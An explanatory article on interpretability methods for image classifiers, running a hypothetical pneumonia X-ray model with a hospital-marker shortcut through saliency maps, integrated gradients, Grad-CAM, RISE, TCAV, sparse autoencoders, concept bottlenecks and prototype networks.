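# Interpretability research and standards for the responsible deployment of vision models

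## Image classifiers and what it means to interpret one

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and gives a score to each of a fixed set of labels. For a chest X-ray, the labels might be "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and the scores 0.87 and 0.13. Such models have uses in medicine, transport and security. The most accurate ones contain millions of numbers that no person chose, and someone who read those numbers would learn almost nothing about why a given X-ray scored 0.87 for pneumonia. Interpretability is how well a given audience can understand the reasons for a model's behaviour. Many writers call this explainability. Research on it spread widely only from about 2017, according to the publication counts in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019).

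### From pixels to label scores

A computer stores a greyscale X-ray as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, often running from 0 for black to 255 for white. A classifier performs a long series of arithmetic operations on that grid. The convolutional neural network (CNN) became the dominant design in computer vision after its results in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain its parts for radiologists in *Convolutional neural networks*.

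The basic tool is a kernel, a small grid of numbers, typically 3 by 3. The network lays the kernel over a patch of the image, multiplies each kernel number by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the nine products. It then moves the kernel along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. For example, a kernel might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The sum is 0 over an even grey area, but 3 × (200 − 20) = 540 where a dark strip of brightness 20 meets a bright strip of 200 on its right, so this kernel detects vertical edges. The grid of sums is called a feature map, and each layer makes many of them with different kernels. Because the network applies each kernel at every position, it can detect a pattern anywhere in the image, which helps when a shadow could be in either lung. For the same reason, nothing in the design gives the margins of the film less weight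 than the lungs.

After each convolution the network sets negative sums to zero, and from time to time it shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Later layers apply their kernels to the maps of earlier ones, so the patterns grow from edges to more complex shapes. The last layers combine everything into one raw score z per label, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

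p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

An image's activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes when it processes that image. They differ from image to image, while the parameters (the kernels and other learned weights) stay fixed once training ends. In interpretability research, a feature is a pattern that the model represents in its activations, for example as a direction. A set of 500 activations gives the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space, and images that share some property may all shift that point in the same direction.

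Training sets the parameters. Developers collect images that people have labelled, run them through the network and measure the error with a loss function. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which for a single image equals −log p of the correct label: about 0.11 if the network gave that label 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards from the output to find the gradient, meaning how much the loss L would change for a small change in each parameter w. Every parameter moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, with a step size that depends on the learning rate α:

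w := w − α · ∂L/∂w

Developers repeat this over many small batches of images. They keep some labelled images out of training and use them for the final test, ideally only once.

With the parameters frozen, one can use the same calculus to compute how much a label's score would change for a small change in each pixel. Displaying the results over the image is one way to make an attribution map (also called a saliency map or heat map), an overlay that scores how much each region counted towards an output.

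*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a serious alternative to CNNs by applying the transformer, a design that had become standard for text, to images. Its vision transformer cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of side P. For 224 × 224 pixels and 16-pixel patches, N is 196. The model turns each patch into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version), adds a learned code for the patch's position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that rely mainly on self-attention. For every vector, the network computes weights over all the vectors and blends them in those proportions. A patch from the corner can therefore affect a patch from the lung in the first layer, whereas a CNN's field of view widens only gradually. The network computes the label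 scores from the final state of the class token.

A vision transformer needs many training examples because it has to learn almost all spatial relations from them, whereas a CNN's design already takes account of which pixels are neighbours. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, without strong regularisation, the models scored a few percentage points below comparable CNNs. Their largest model, with 632 million parameters, reached 88.55% accuracy after training first on 303 million images and then on ImageNet. Their smallest model has 86 million parameters.

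### A hypothetical X-ray model

Suppose a developer trains a pneumonia classifier on 10,000 chest films, half from each of two hospitals. Hospital A is a referral centre where 80% of the films show pneumonia, and its radiographers place a small metal marker in the corner of every film. Hospital B sees milder cases, has pneumonia on 10% of its films, and uses no marker. The rule "marker means pneumonia, no marker means none" classifies 4,000 of A's films and 4,500 of B's correctly, which gives 85% accuracy without any information from the lungs. Training strengthens whatever lowers the loss, and the marker lowers it a great deal. Say the finished model relies mainly on the marker and to a small extent on the lungs, and scores 93% on test films from the same two hospitals.

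Hospital C then buys the classifier. The hospital marks every film, and 10% of its patients have pneumonia. Classifying by the marker alone would label every patient as ill and be correct for 10% of them.

A cue like the marker is a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traced the demand for interpretability to such mismatches, where accuracy on a test set fails to capture what matters once a model is in service. One of his examples is a model trained on patient records that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for people with asthma, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A test on films from C would probably expose the X-ray model's failure faster than any explanation, but an explanation could identify the cause and perhaps provide a warning before anyone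 had films from C to test on.

### A word without an agreed meaning

Lipton's main complaint was that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, as though everyone already agreed on its meaning. Researchers wanted different things from interpretability: grounds for trust, hints about causes, some assurance that a model would transfer to new settings, information for a human decision-maker, or fair treatment. They also used the word for different properties. Some meant that a person could step through the entire model in reasonable time (simulatability). Others meant that each input and parameter had an intuitive meaning (decomposability), or that the training procedure had known mathematical properties. Others meant only that some explanation was available after the fact.

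Whether a model counts as interpretable depends on which of these meanings is used. A linear model, the usual example of an interpretable one, is not simulatable when it has too many inputs and not decomposable when engineers have heavily processed those inputs. A small neural network could be easier to understand than a deep decision tree. Lipton recommended that anyone who claims interpretability should define it, and that anyone who offers explanations after the fact should state their purpose and show evidence that they achieve it.

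Researchers have not agreed on the terms since. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues covered about 400 publications and still found no common understanding. They distinguish interpretability, a passive quality of a model, from explainability, the active steps a model takes to clarify its workings. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the two words interchangeably.

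The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have since tried to standardize the field's terms. In their technical specification TS 6254, ISO/IEC (2025) concede "a certain terminological inconsistency" and choose "explainability" as the umbrella term. An AI system is explainable if it "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for what it does. Transparency is a separate property, which means that "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". A developer could make a system transparent with a data sheet on training sources, error rates and known limitations, without making it at all explainable.

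For the X-ray model, the data sheet might be more useful. A reader who learned that hospital A supplied 4,000 of the 4,500 pneumonia films, and marked all of them, could guess the problem without seeing inside the model. The word "transparency" should still be used carefully, since Lipton used it to mean understanding the mechanism, which is close to what ISO/IEC mean by explainability.

### Kinds of explanation

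ISO/IEC call an explanation local if it describes how a model reached a single prediction, and global if it describes how the model reaches its predictions in general. An attribution map for one patient's film is local. The statement that the marker raises the pneumonia score across all films is global. A few maps are not enough to establish a global explanation. Ten maps from hospital B, for example, would show no marker, because B has none. Lipton noted that changing a single pixel may produce a very different gradient-based map, so one such map is weak evidence even about similar images.

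A second distinction is where the explanation comes from. A post hoc explanation comes from analysing a model after training, and it can be applied to a network that was not designed to be understood. An inherently interpretable model makes decisions through a process that people can follow. ISO/IEC note that open access to a model's parameters is not enough for this when there are millions of them. An inherently interpretable X-ray model might first score findings that radiologists have names for, such as cloudiness in the lower lung, and then add up those scores using weights shown on the screen.

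The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for such models, saying that their explanations are more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. They point out that researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it. In the X-ray version, a score labelled "cloudiness" could actually track the marker if most of the cloudy films in training carried one.

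### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. The X-ray model relies on the corner of the film, so a map that highlights the corner is faithful even though it looks like a malfunction. A map that highlights the lower left lung would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this kind of explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who wrongly believes that an explanation reflects how a program predicted reoffending.

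They also show why user evaluations can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A tool could explain a text classifier by highlighting random meaningful words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this tool, because sensible-looking highlights would indicate correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Experts can't certify an explanation by inspecting it either, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it.

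Every explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect critics to find counterexamples to any method. They ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no. Researchers have not settled how to measure those degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers can assess it only through indirect measures that rest on different assumptions.

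### What five parties need to know

The ISO/IEC definition of explainability depends on "a given human audience", and the X-ray model has at least five audiences. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes similar audiences for a real system that predicts how long intensive-care patients will stay. Its developers wanted reliability and performance, hospital management wanted legal compliance and staff acceptance, and clinicians wanted something usable that would help them rely on the system to the right degree. Patients needed correct and fair decisions, and authorities cared about compliance.

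The developer of the X-ray model needs to know in technical detail what drives its scores across all films, because the developer can respond by cropping the margins, blanking out the marker, collecting other films or retraining the model. Existing tools suit developers best. According to *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), many methods are most understandable to the people who build them, and many organisations that talk about giving users insight use the methods only internally.

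A regulator has to decide, usually before the model reaches any patient, whether the evidence supports the intended use. That requires a global explanation and some reason to believe it is faithful. After an accident, the regulator may want a local explanation of one past output. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) sorts explanations by this timing, according to whether they come before a prediction, along with it, or afterwards. The assessment may also not be independent. Hummel and colleagues concluded that their system would go through self-assessment under the EU AI Act, in which case the developer partly takes on the regulator's role.

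The hospital that buys the model (the "deployer" under the Act) needs to know whether it will work on the hospital's own films. Hospital C would want to know where the training images came from, how the model performed at sites that mark every film, and which changes in local practice could make it less accurate. An explanation of a single output reveals little of this.

A radiologist at C has one film on the screen with a score of 0.87 beside it, and she needs to know within seconds whether to believe the score. McDermid and colleagues assign this situation a local explanation delivered with the prediction. A faithful map would help her, because if it highlights a corner of the film, she has good reason to disregard the score. But physicians may want something else. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that they put contextual plausibility ahead of technical explanations, and the contextually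 plausible map is the misleading one that highlights the lung.

The patient may never see the score. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* discusses a proposal by the ethicists Ploug and Holm that patients who want to contest a decision need to know how the system uses their personal data, what risk of bias it carries, how well it performs, and how large a part it played in the diagnosis. A heat map provides none of this information. Telling patients that the program had reacted to a piece of metal would give them grounds for a challenge, but somebody else would have to discover this first.

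No single explanation meets all these needs. A map with a bright corner can alert the radiologist to a problem with one film and give the developer something to investigate, but it doesn't show the regulator how often the marker matters. Suppose instead the developer reports that blanking out the marker lowers the pneumonia score by 0.5 on average. That result is useful to the developer and the regulator, but the radiologist still cannot tell whether this particular patient is ill, and the patient would need a plainer explanation.

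More careful presentation would not remove the conflict, because the parties need different content as well as different wording. ISO/IEC observe that an explanation for an end user, such as a loan applicant, can focus on the aspects that the person understands and controls, and so "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness". That may be reasonable for an applicant who wants to know what to change next time. For the X-ray model, it could leave out the model's use of the marker, the one fact that everybody needs, because neither the patient nor the radiologist would think of the marker as a reason for a diagnosis.

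## How the main interpretation methods work

Several established methods can help explain why the X-ray model gave a film a score of 0.87, and the choice among them depends partly on access to the model. The developer has the parameters and can compute any activation or gradient. A hospital that sends films to a remote server and receives only scores can compute neither, so it can use only methods that work from inputs and outputs. Every method also discards some information, which can usually be identified from its formula.

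### Attribution maps

In a linear classifier the score for a label is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear. But Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the fact that a linear function approximates the score S_c of label c for images very close to a given image I₀:

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

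The saliency map shows the absolute value of the gradient w at each pixel (for a colour image, the largest of the three channel values). The method needs access to gradients, but it takes very little computation because it uses a single backward pass through the network.

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to the score. Take a two-pixel image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 200, and a score of 2x₁ + 0.1x₂. The whole score of 20 comes from x₂, yet the map assigns 2 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so a viewer cannot tell whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

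Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's own value gives the right answer here (0 and 20), but it fails where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the only input gets no credit for the output. Similarly, if the marker in the X-ray is already so bright that a little more brightness would not change the score, a gradient map may leave the corner dark.

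Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a baseline x′, usually a black image, and accumulates the gradients of the model's output F along the straight line between the two:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In practice, users fade the image in from black, average each pixel's gradient over the steps, and multiply the average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). Exact attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness, so users can compare their own sum with this difference to see whether they have taken enough steps.

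The choice of baseline affects which evidence integrated gradients can show. A black pixel is identical to a black baseline, so its attribution is zero however the model uses it. Air-filled lung looks dark on an X-ray, so if the model treats clear lung as evidence against pneumonia, integrated gradients with a black baseline will show little of that evidence.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms, partly because they thought no empirical test could distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the explanation. One axiom requires that two networks with identical outputs on every input receive identical attributions. Another requires that an input receive a nonzero attribution if changing it alone from its baseline value changes the output. Only methods that integrate gradients along some path satisfy these axioms and a few further conditions. Among methods that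 use a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists other sets of axioms that single out the same method, but notes that each of these results fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

An example in the 2017 paper shows how much freedom remains in dividing credit among inputs. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input equal to 1. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages each input's contribution over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective".

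Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks, works on the feature maps of a late layer instead of on pixels. The reasoning is that late layers respond to larger, more meaningful patterns and still keep track of where those patterns are. The method first gives each feature map A^k a weight, the average gradient of the label's raw score y^c over the map's Z cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

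α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

A case with two 2 × 2 maps is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the first map responds to the metal marker, which is at the top left of the film, and has a weight of 0.5 for the pneumonia label. The second responds to clear lung at the bottom right, and has a weight of −1:

A¹ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]], α₁ = 0.5

A² = [[0, 0], [0, 2]], α₂ = −1

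α₁A¹ + α₂A² = [[2, 0], [0, −2]]

L = [[2, 0], [0, 0]]

The map shows only a bright top-left corner. The clear lung counted against pneumonia as heavily as the marker counted for it, but the ReLU changed its −2 to 0, the same value as the two empty cells. Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU because without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object named by the label. They also offer a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients. In this example it gives [[0, 0], [0, 2]], which shows the evidence against pneumonia. A product that displays only the standard map hides that evidence from its users.

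The averaging also loses information. The weight of 0.5 could come from a gradient of 2 in the top-left cell and 0 in the other three, in which case the highlight is in the right place. But it could also come from a gradient of 2 in the bottom-right cell, where A¹ is empty, and 0 in the others. The picture would be the same, even though a small change to the activation in the highlighted cell would not affect the score.

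Grad-CAM needs one forward pass to get the activations and part of a backward pass to get the gradients. Its output is coarse. In VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, the maps from the last convolutional layer have 14 × 14 cells. Each cell stands for a 16 × 16 block of a 224 × 224-pixel image, so a small marker and the shoulder next to it could easily share a cell. Software smooths the result to make an overlay.

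The original Grad-CAM paper describes a case where the method helped developers find a bias. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image-search results for each. The maps showed the network relying on faces and hairstyles. The team then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the totals the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on more balanced test images rose from 82% to 90%. The maps suggested the gender bias, but the team needed the count and the retraining to confirm it.

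RISE needs no access to the inside of the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover the image with thousands of random masks, record the score f for each masked version, and give every pixel λ the average score over the versions in which that pixel was visible:

S(λ) ≈ 1/(E[M] · N) × Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

Here N is the number of masks, M_i(λ) is the visibility of pixel λ under mask i, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M] corrects for how often pixels are visible. To make a mask, the program switches each cell of a 7 × 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, and shifts it by a random amount. It uses a coarse grid because masking individual pixels would require far more samples, and because slight pixel changes can make a network's scores jump.

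Suppose the X-ray model gives 0.9 whenever the marker is visible and 0.1 whenever a mask hides it, whatever else is in view. Marker pixels get a value of 0.9. A lung pixel gets about 0.5 even though it has no influence, because the marker is visible in half of the versions that show that pixel. Only the contrast between regions is meaningful, so a display that coloured every value above 0.4 would make the lungs look important.

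RISE is slow because it runs the model on thousands of masked images to explain one prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for VGG-16 and 8,000 for the deeper ResNet50, and some of the maps were still noisy. The masked images are also unlike anything the model saw in training, so part of the map may reflect the effect of unfamiliar inputs. Petsiuk and colleagues raise this problem when discussing tests that remove or insert pixels, noting that a classifier might label an oval region on a blank canvas a balloon. Their deletion test blanks out the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how fast the model's score falls. On ResNet50, RISE got 0.108 and Grad-CAM got 0.123 (lower is better), but the test may have favoured RISE because RISE also works by blanking out pixels.

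Any attribution map shows which parts of an image matter to a network's output, but not what about those parts matters. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the map picked out lesions on the retina, with positive values around their edges and negative values inside. A specialist can see from this that a lesion's boundary matters, but not whether the network responds to the boundary's colour, sharpness or shape. The researchers acknowledge that they don't address interactions between inputs or the network's logic. Later proofs set firmer limits on what attribution can establish.

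### Concepts and features inside the network

Feature visualisation produces a picture of what a part of the network responds to. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and changed its pixels, with the parameters frozen, to make a label's score as high as possible:

maximise over I: S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

The second term, in which λ is now a constant, discourages extreme pixel values. The method maximises the raw score S_c rather than the softmax probability because the optimiser could raise the probability just by lowering the other labels' scores. Replacing S_c with the activation of one unit shows what that unit responds to. The method requires gradients but no images, so someone who has the model but has lost the training data can still use it. For the X-ray model, the optimised image might contain bright, marker-like shapes near its edges.

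Someone still has to interpret the optimised image, which is also an extreme case. The online article *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that optimisation generally yields one example that activates a feature very strongly, and that this example may show only one "facet" of what the feature responds to. Real images from a dataset can also include examples that activate the feature more weakly. For the X-ray model, those might include the ordinary films that the unit usually responds to.

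Network Dissection replaces the human interpreter with a labelled dataset. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged several image collections in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and textures, and added colour labels. For each unit k of a convolutional network they found the activation level that the unit exceeds in only 0.5% of all positions. The region above that level in an image x is the unit's mask, M_k(x), and they compared it with the labelled region L_c(x) for each concept c:

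IoU = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The score is the total area where a unit's masks overlap the concept, divided by the total area covered by either, with both totals taken over the whole dataset. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04, which is a lenient standard. If a unit's masks cover 100 pixels, the concept covers 300, and 16 pixels overlap, the score is 16/384, or just over 0.04, even though 84% of the unit's region lies outside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. In one network, people judged 71% of the method's labels to be good descriptions in the last convolutional layer, but only 37% in the first.

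Labelling individual units makes sense only if a single unit can mean something. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly rotating the activation space of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. The rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of the original units, and a matching change in the next layer keeps the network's outputs the same. After the rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The original units therefore matched concepts better than random mixtures of them did. The result also shows that two networks can be equally accurate while one is much easier to label.

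Network Dissection requires only activations and forward passes, but it is limited by the concepts labelled in its dataset. Bau and colleagues state that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from their dataset. For example, a collection of everyday scenes has no label for a radiographer's marker, so a unit that responded only to such markers would be classed as uninterpretable or given the name of a vaguely similar object.

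With concept activation vectors, users can supply the missing concept themselves. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the aim as finding out whether a concept such as "woman" mattered when a model predicted "doctor". The method's name is TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors, and it comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The user collects images that contain the concept and random images for comparison, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at a chosen layer. The vector v that points across the boundary, towards the concept, is the concept activation vector. For each image x of the label under study, the method computes how the label's score h would change if the activations a(x) moved slightly in that direction:

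S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

TCAV score = share of the label's images for which S(x) > 0

If the developer of the X-ray model assembled films with and without a marker and got a score of 0.95, it would mean that a small shift towards "marker" raises the pneumonia score in 95% of pneumonia films, which is a global finding about the model. The user needs access to activations and gradients, but doesn't have to retrain the model or have known about the concept during training.

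The score counts only the signs of the effects, not their sizes, so 0.95 could describe a large effect or a negligible one. Any direction gives some score, even one learned from two sets of random images, so users repeat the procedure with random sets and keep only results that differ clearly from the random ones. The direction may also represent more than the user intended. For example, if all the films with the marker come from hospital A, whose machine makes slightly darker images, v may partly represent darkness. A developer also has to suspect the marker before testing for it.

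Sparse autoencoders produce candidate features without anyone listing them first. They are meant to deal with a difficulty that limits Network Dissection: a network seems to represent more features than it has units, so many units respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) writes out the common TopK version:

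c = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec c + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The encoder subtracts an offset b from the activation vector x, then uses the matrix W_enc to give each dictionary feature a value. The TopK step keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space, and the decoder adds up the columns of the remaining features to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to make x̂ as close to x as possible. The loss doesn't measure whether the features make sense to people, but researchers hope that features will tend to be meaningful if very few are active at a time.

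In a small example, activations have two coordinates, the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the offset is zero, and the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction. The activation (3, 4) gives the values 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, only the largest value is kept, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs (3, 4) exactly. The activation (3, 1) gives 3, 1 and 2.6. Only the 3 is kept, so the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the loss is 1. The third feature is left out of the description even though its value was 2.6.

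Earlier autoencoders had no fixed k and instead penalized the sum of the feature values. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) says this penalty suppresses weaker features, and proposes adding new penalties to the TopK design. Another common problem is dead features, which are dictionary entries that never become active. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) adds a loss term to train the dead features to represent what the active ones miss.

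Researchers train these autoencoders on different parts of a vision transformer. *Beyond Interpretability* uses only the class token, so each feature describes the whole image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses all tokens from every layer. A feature learned from patch tokens has a location in the image, which would help with a case like the marker.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on late-layer patch vectors from six vision transformers, using about 1.28 million images and k = 38. The dictionaries were ten times as large as the vectors, which meant 7,680 features for most of the models. At most 2.5% of the features were dead, but the autoencoders accounted for only 71% to 90% of the variance in the activations. For the models with the poorest reconstruction, the dictionary missed more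 than a quarter of the variance, which could include a shortcut.

The dictionaries were also only partly reproducible. Colin and colleagues retrained each autoencoder from a different random start and counted a feature as stable if the new dictionary contained one with a cosine similarity above 0.5 (within 60 degrees). A match at that threshold is much closer than two random directions in 768 dimensions would be, but far from identical. Between 50% and 84% of features were stable, depending on the model. For CLIP, a widely used model trained on images with captions, half the dictionary had no counterpart in the second run. Because a different random seed replaces so many features, it is hard to treat them as concepts the model itself uses, although the stable ones deserve more confidence.

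A sparse autoencoder needs activations from a very large number of images. The 10,000 chest films in the running example would give about 2 million patch vectors (196 per film), while Colin and colleagues had about 250 million for most of their models. Their results may therefore not carry over to a small medical classifier. The features are also numbered directions without names. Colin and colleagues explained a feature to participants with a synthetic image from feature visualisation, nine photographs that activated the feature strongly, and RISE maps showing where it responded. They ranked features by importance using gradients multiplied by activations. Such an explanation has the weaknesses of all the methods used to make it. People also understood the features of some models considerably better than those of others.

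A feature may be active on every film with a marker and still not affect the pneumonia score. To test whether it does, the developer can set the feature's value to zero, put the altered vector back into the network, and see whether the score falls.

### Models built to be read

All the methods described so far are post hoc. *Explainable Image Classification* (Kamakshi and Krishnan, 2023) uses the term "antehoc" for explanations that developers build into the classifier, so a hospital cannot add them to a product it has already bought.

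A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. A network first turns the image into scores for named concepts, c = g(x), and a second, usually simple, model computes the label from those scores alone, y = f(c). Training therefore requires concept labels as well as diagnoses. With ten concepts and 10,000 films, radiologists would have to provide 100,000 judgements. The developer can train the two parts separately, or together with a combined loss:

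loss = loss(label) + λ Σ_j loss(concept j)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. For an X-ray model with two concepts, the second step might be

z = 4 × cloudiness + 2 × fluid − 2

with the probability of pneumonia equal to 1/(1 + exp(−z)). A film with cloudiness 0.9 and fluid 0.2 gets z = 2.0 and a probability of 0.88. The radiologist looks at the film, decides that the cloudy area is only a fold of skin, and sets cloudiness to 0. Now z is −1.6 and the probability is 0.17. She has corrected the model on a point that she is trained to judge, and the prediction changed at once without any retraining. None of the post hoc methods offers her anything like this, although the correction applies only to the one film, and the model will make the same mistake on the next skin fold.

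The explanation is exact for the second step. But the first step is still an ordinary deep network, so its "cloudiness" score could reflect the marker rather than cloudiness (see section 1).

Concept leakage is a subtler problem that can arise even when the concept labels are good. Concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, so they can carry information besides whether the lung is cloudy. Suppose joint training has led the first network to give cloudy films 0.95 if they have a marker and 0.60 if they don't. Both values are above 0.5, so a check of concept accuracy counts both as correct. But with fluid at 0.2, the pneumonia probability is 0.90 for the film with the marker and 0.69 for the one without. The screen shows the whole difference as due to cloudiness, although it comes from information about the marker that passed through the bottleneck in the cloudiness score.

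Leakage also undermines corrections. If the label model was trained on values such as 0.60 and 0.95, a radiologist who enters 1 for "cloudy" gives it a value that was rare in training, and the prediction may get worse. Developers can prevent this leakage by training the two parts separately and passing only yes-or-no concepts to the label model. The label model then loses the extra information, and accuracy may drop if the list of concepts is too short. Some designs recover the accuracy by adding a few unnamed outputs next to the concepts, but the marker can then influence the prediction through those outputs.

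How much accuracy is lost depends mainly on how complete the concepts are. Two films with the same concept scores must get the same prediction, so whatever the list leaves out is lost unless it leaks into the scores. Kamakshi and Krishnan treat the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as a long-standing problem of the field, but no single figure for it would apply across tasks. Selvaraju and colleagues report one example of an early and fairly mild restriction, a version of VGG-16 in which the label scores are simple weighted averages of the last feature maps. Its top-1 error on ImageNet was 33.4%, against 30.4% for the ordinary version. More recently, Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and the interpretability of features across six transformers. However, only a very strong relationship would be detectable with six models, and none of them had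 a concept bottleneck.

Even a careful measurement of the accuracy lost by using a bottleneck model can mislead if the test images contain the shortcut. The X-ray model scores 93% at hospitals A and B because it relies on the marker. A bottleneck model that used only the lungs might score 88% there, an apparent loss of five points, but do far better than the original at hospital C. Developers should measure the loss on X-rays from the place where they plan to use the model.

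Prototype networks give reasons in the form of comparisons. ProtoPNet, which Cynthia Rudin and her co-workers developed, starts with convolutional layers that turn the image into a grid of vectors, one for each region. It also learns a set of prototype vectors for each label. For every prototype p, the network finds the region vector v that lies closest to it and converts the squared distance d² = ‖v − p‖² into a similarity:

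similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 10 give similarities of about 2.4, 0.7 and 0.1, so only close matches count for much. The label score is a weighted sum of the similarities. From time to time during training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the nearest region vector from a real training image of the same label. As a result, the network can display every prototype as a fragment of an actual film, and the explanation takes the form "this area resembles that area of a training film, which added 1.8 to the pneumonia score".

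If the X-ray model were a prototype network, one of its pneumonia prototypes might well be the corner of a film with a metal marker in it. The developer could find and remove it by looking through the prototypes once, before the model was used on any patient. Other shortcuts would be harder to spot, because the network measures similarity between vectors, and the vectors for two regions can be close for reasons that are invisible in the two fragments, such as overall brightness or a texture left by one hospital's scanner. A radiologist who sees two patches of cloudy lung side by side will naturally assume that they matched because of the cloudiness. Each region's vector may also depend on a much larger part of the image than the fragment shown.

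### The methods applied to the X-ray model

Some of these methods require more access to the model than some users have. The choice among the rest depends on what the user wants to know.

| Method | What the user needs | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Gradients | Which pixels of this film would change the pneumonia score most if they changed slightly? | How much did the marker contribute, if the score has levelled off? |
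| Integrated gradients | Gradients and a baseline image | How does the difference in score between this film and a black one divide among the pixels? | Did dark, clear lung count against pneumonia? |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients | Which broad areas contain patterns that raise the score? | What lowered the score, and which pattern in the bright area matters? |
| RISE | Inputs and outputs only | Which areas go with a high score when they are visible? | How much of the map comes from the model's reaction to masked films? |
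| Feature visualisation | Gradients | What image pushes the pneumonia score, or a single unit, to an extreme? | Does anything like that image influence the scores of ordinary films? |
| Network Dissection | Activations and a labelled image collection | Which units match concepts on a prepared list? | Is there a unit for the marker, if the list has no markers? |
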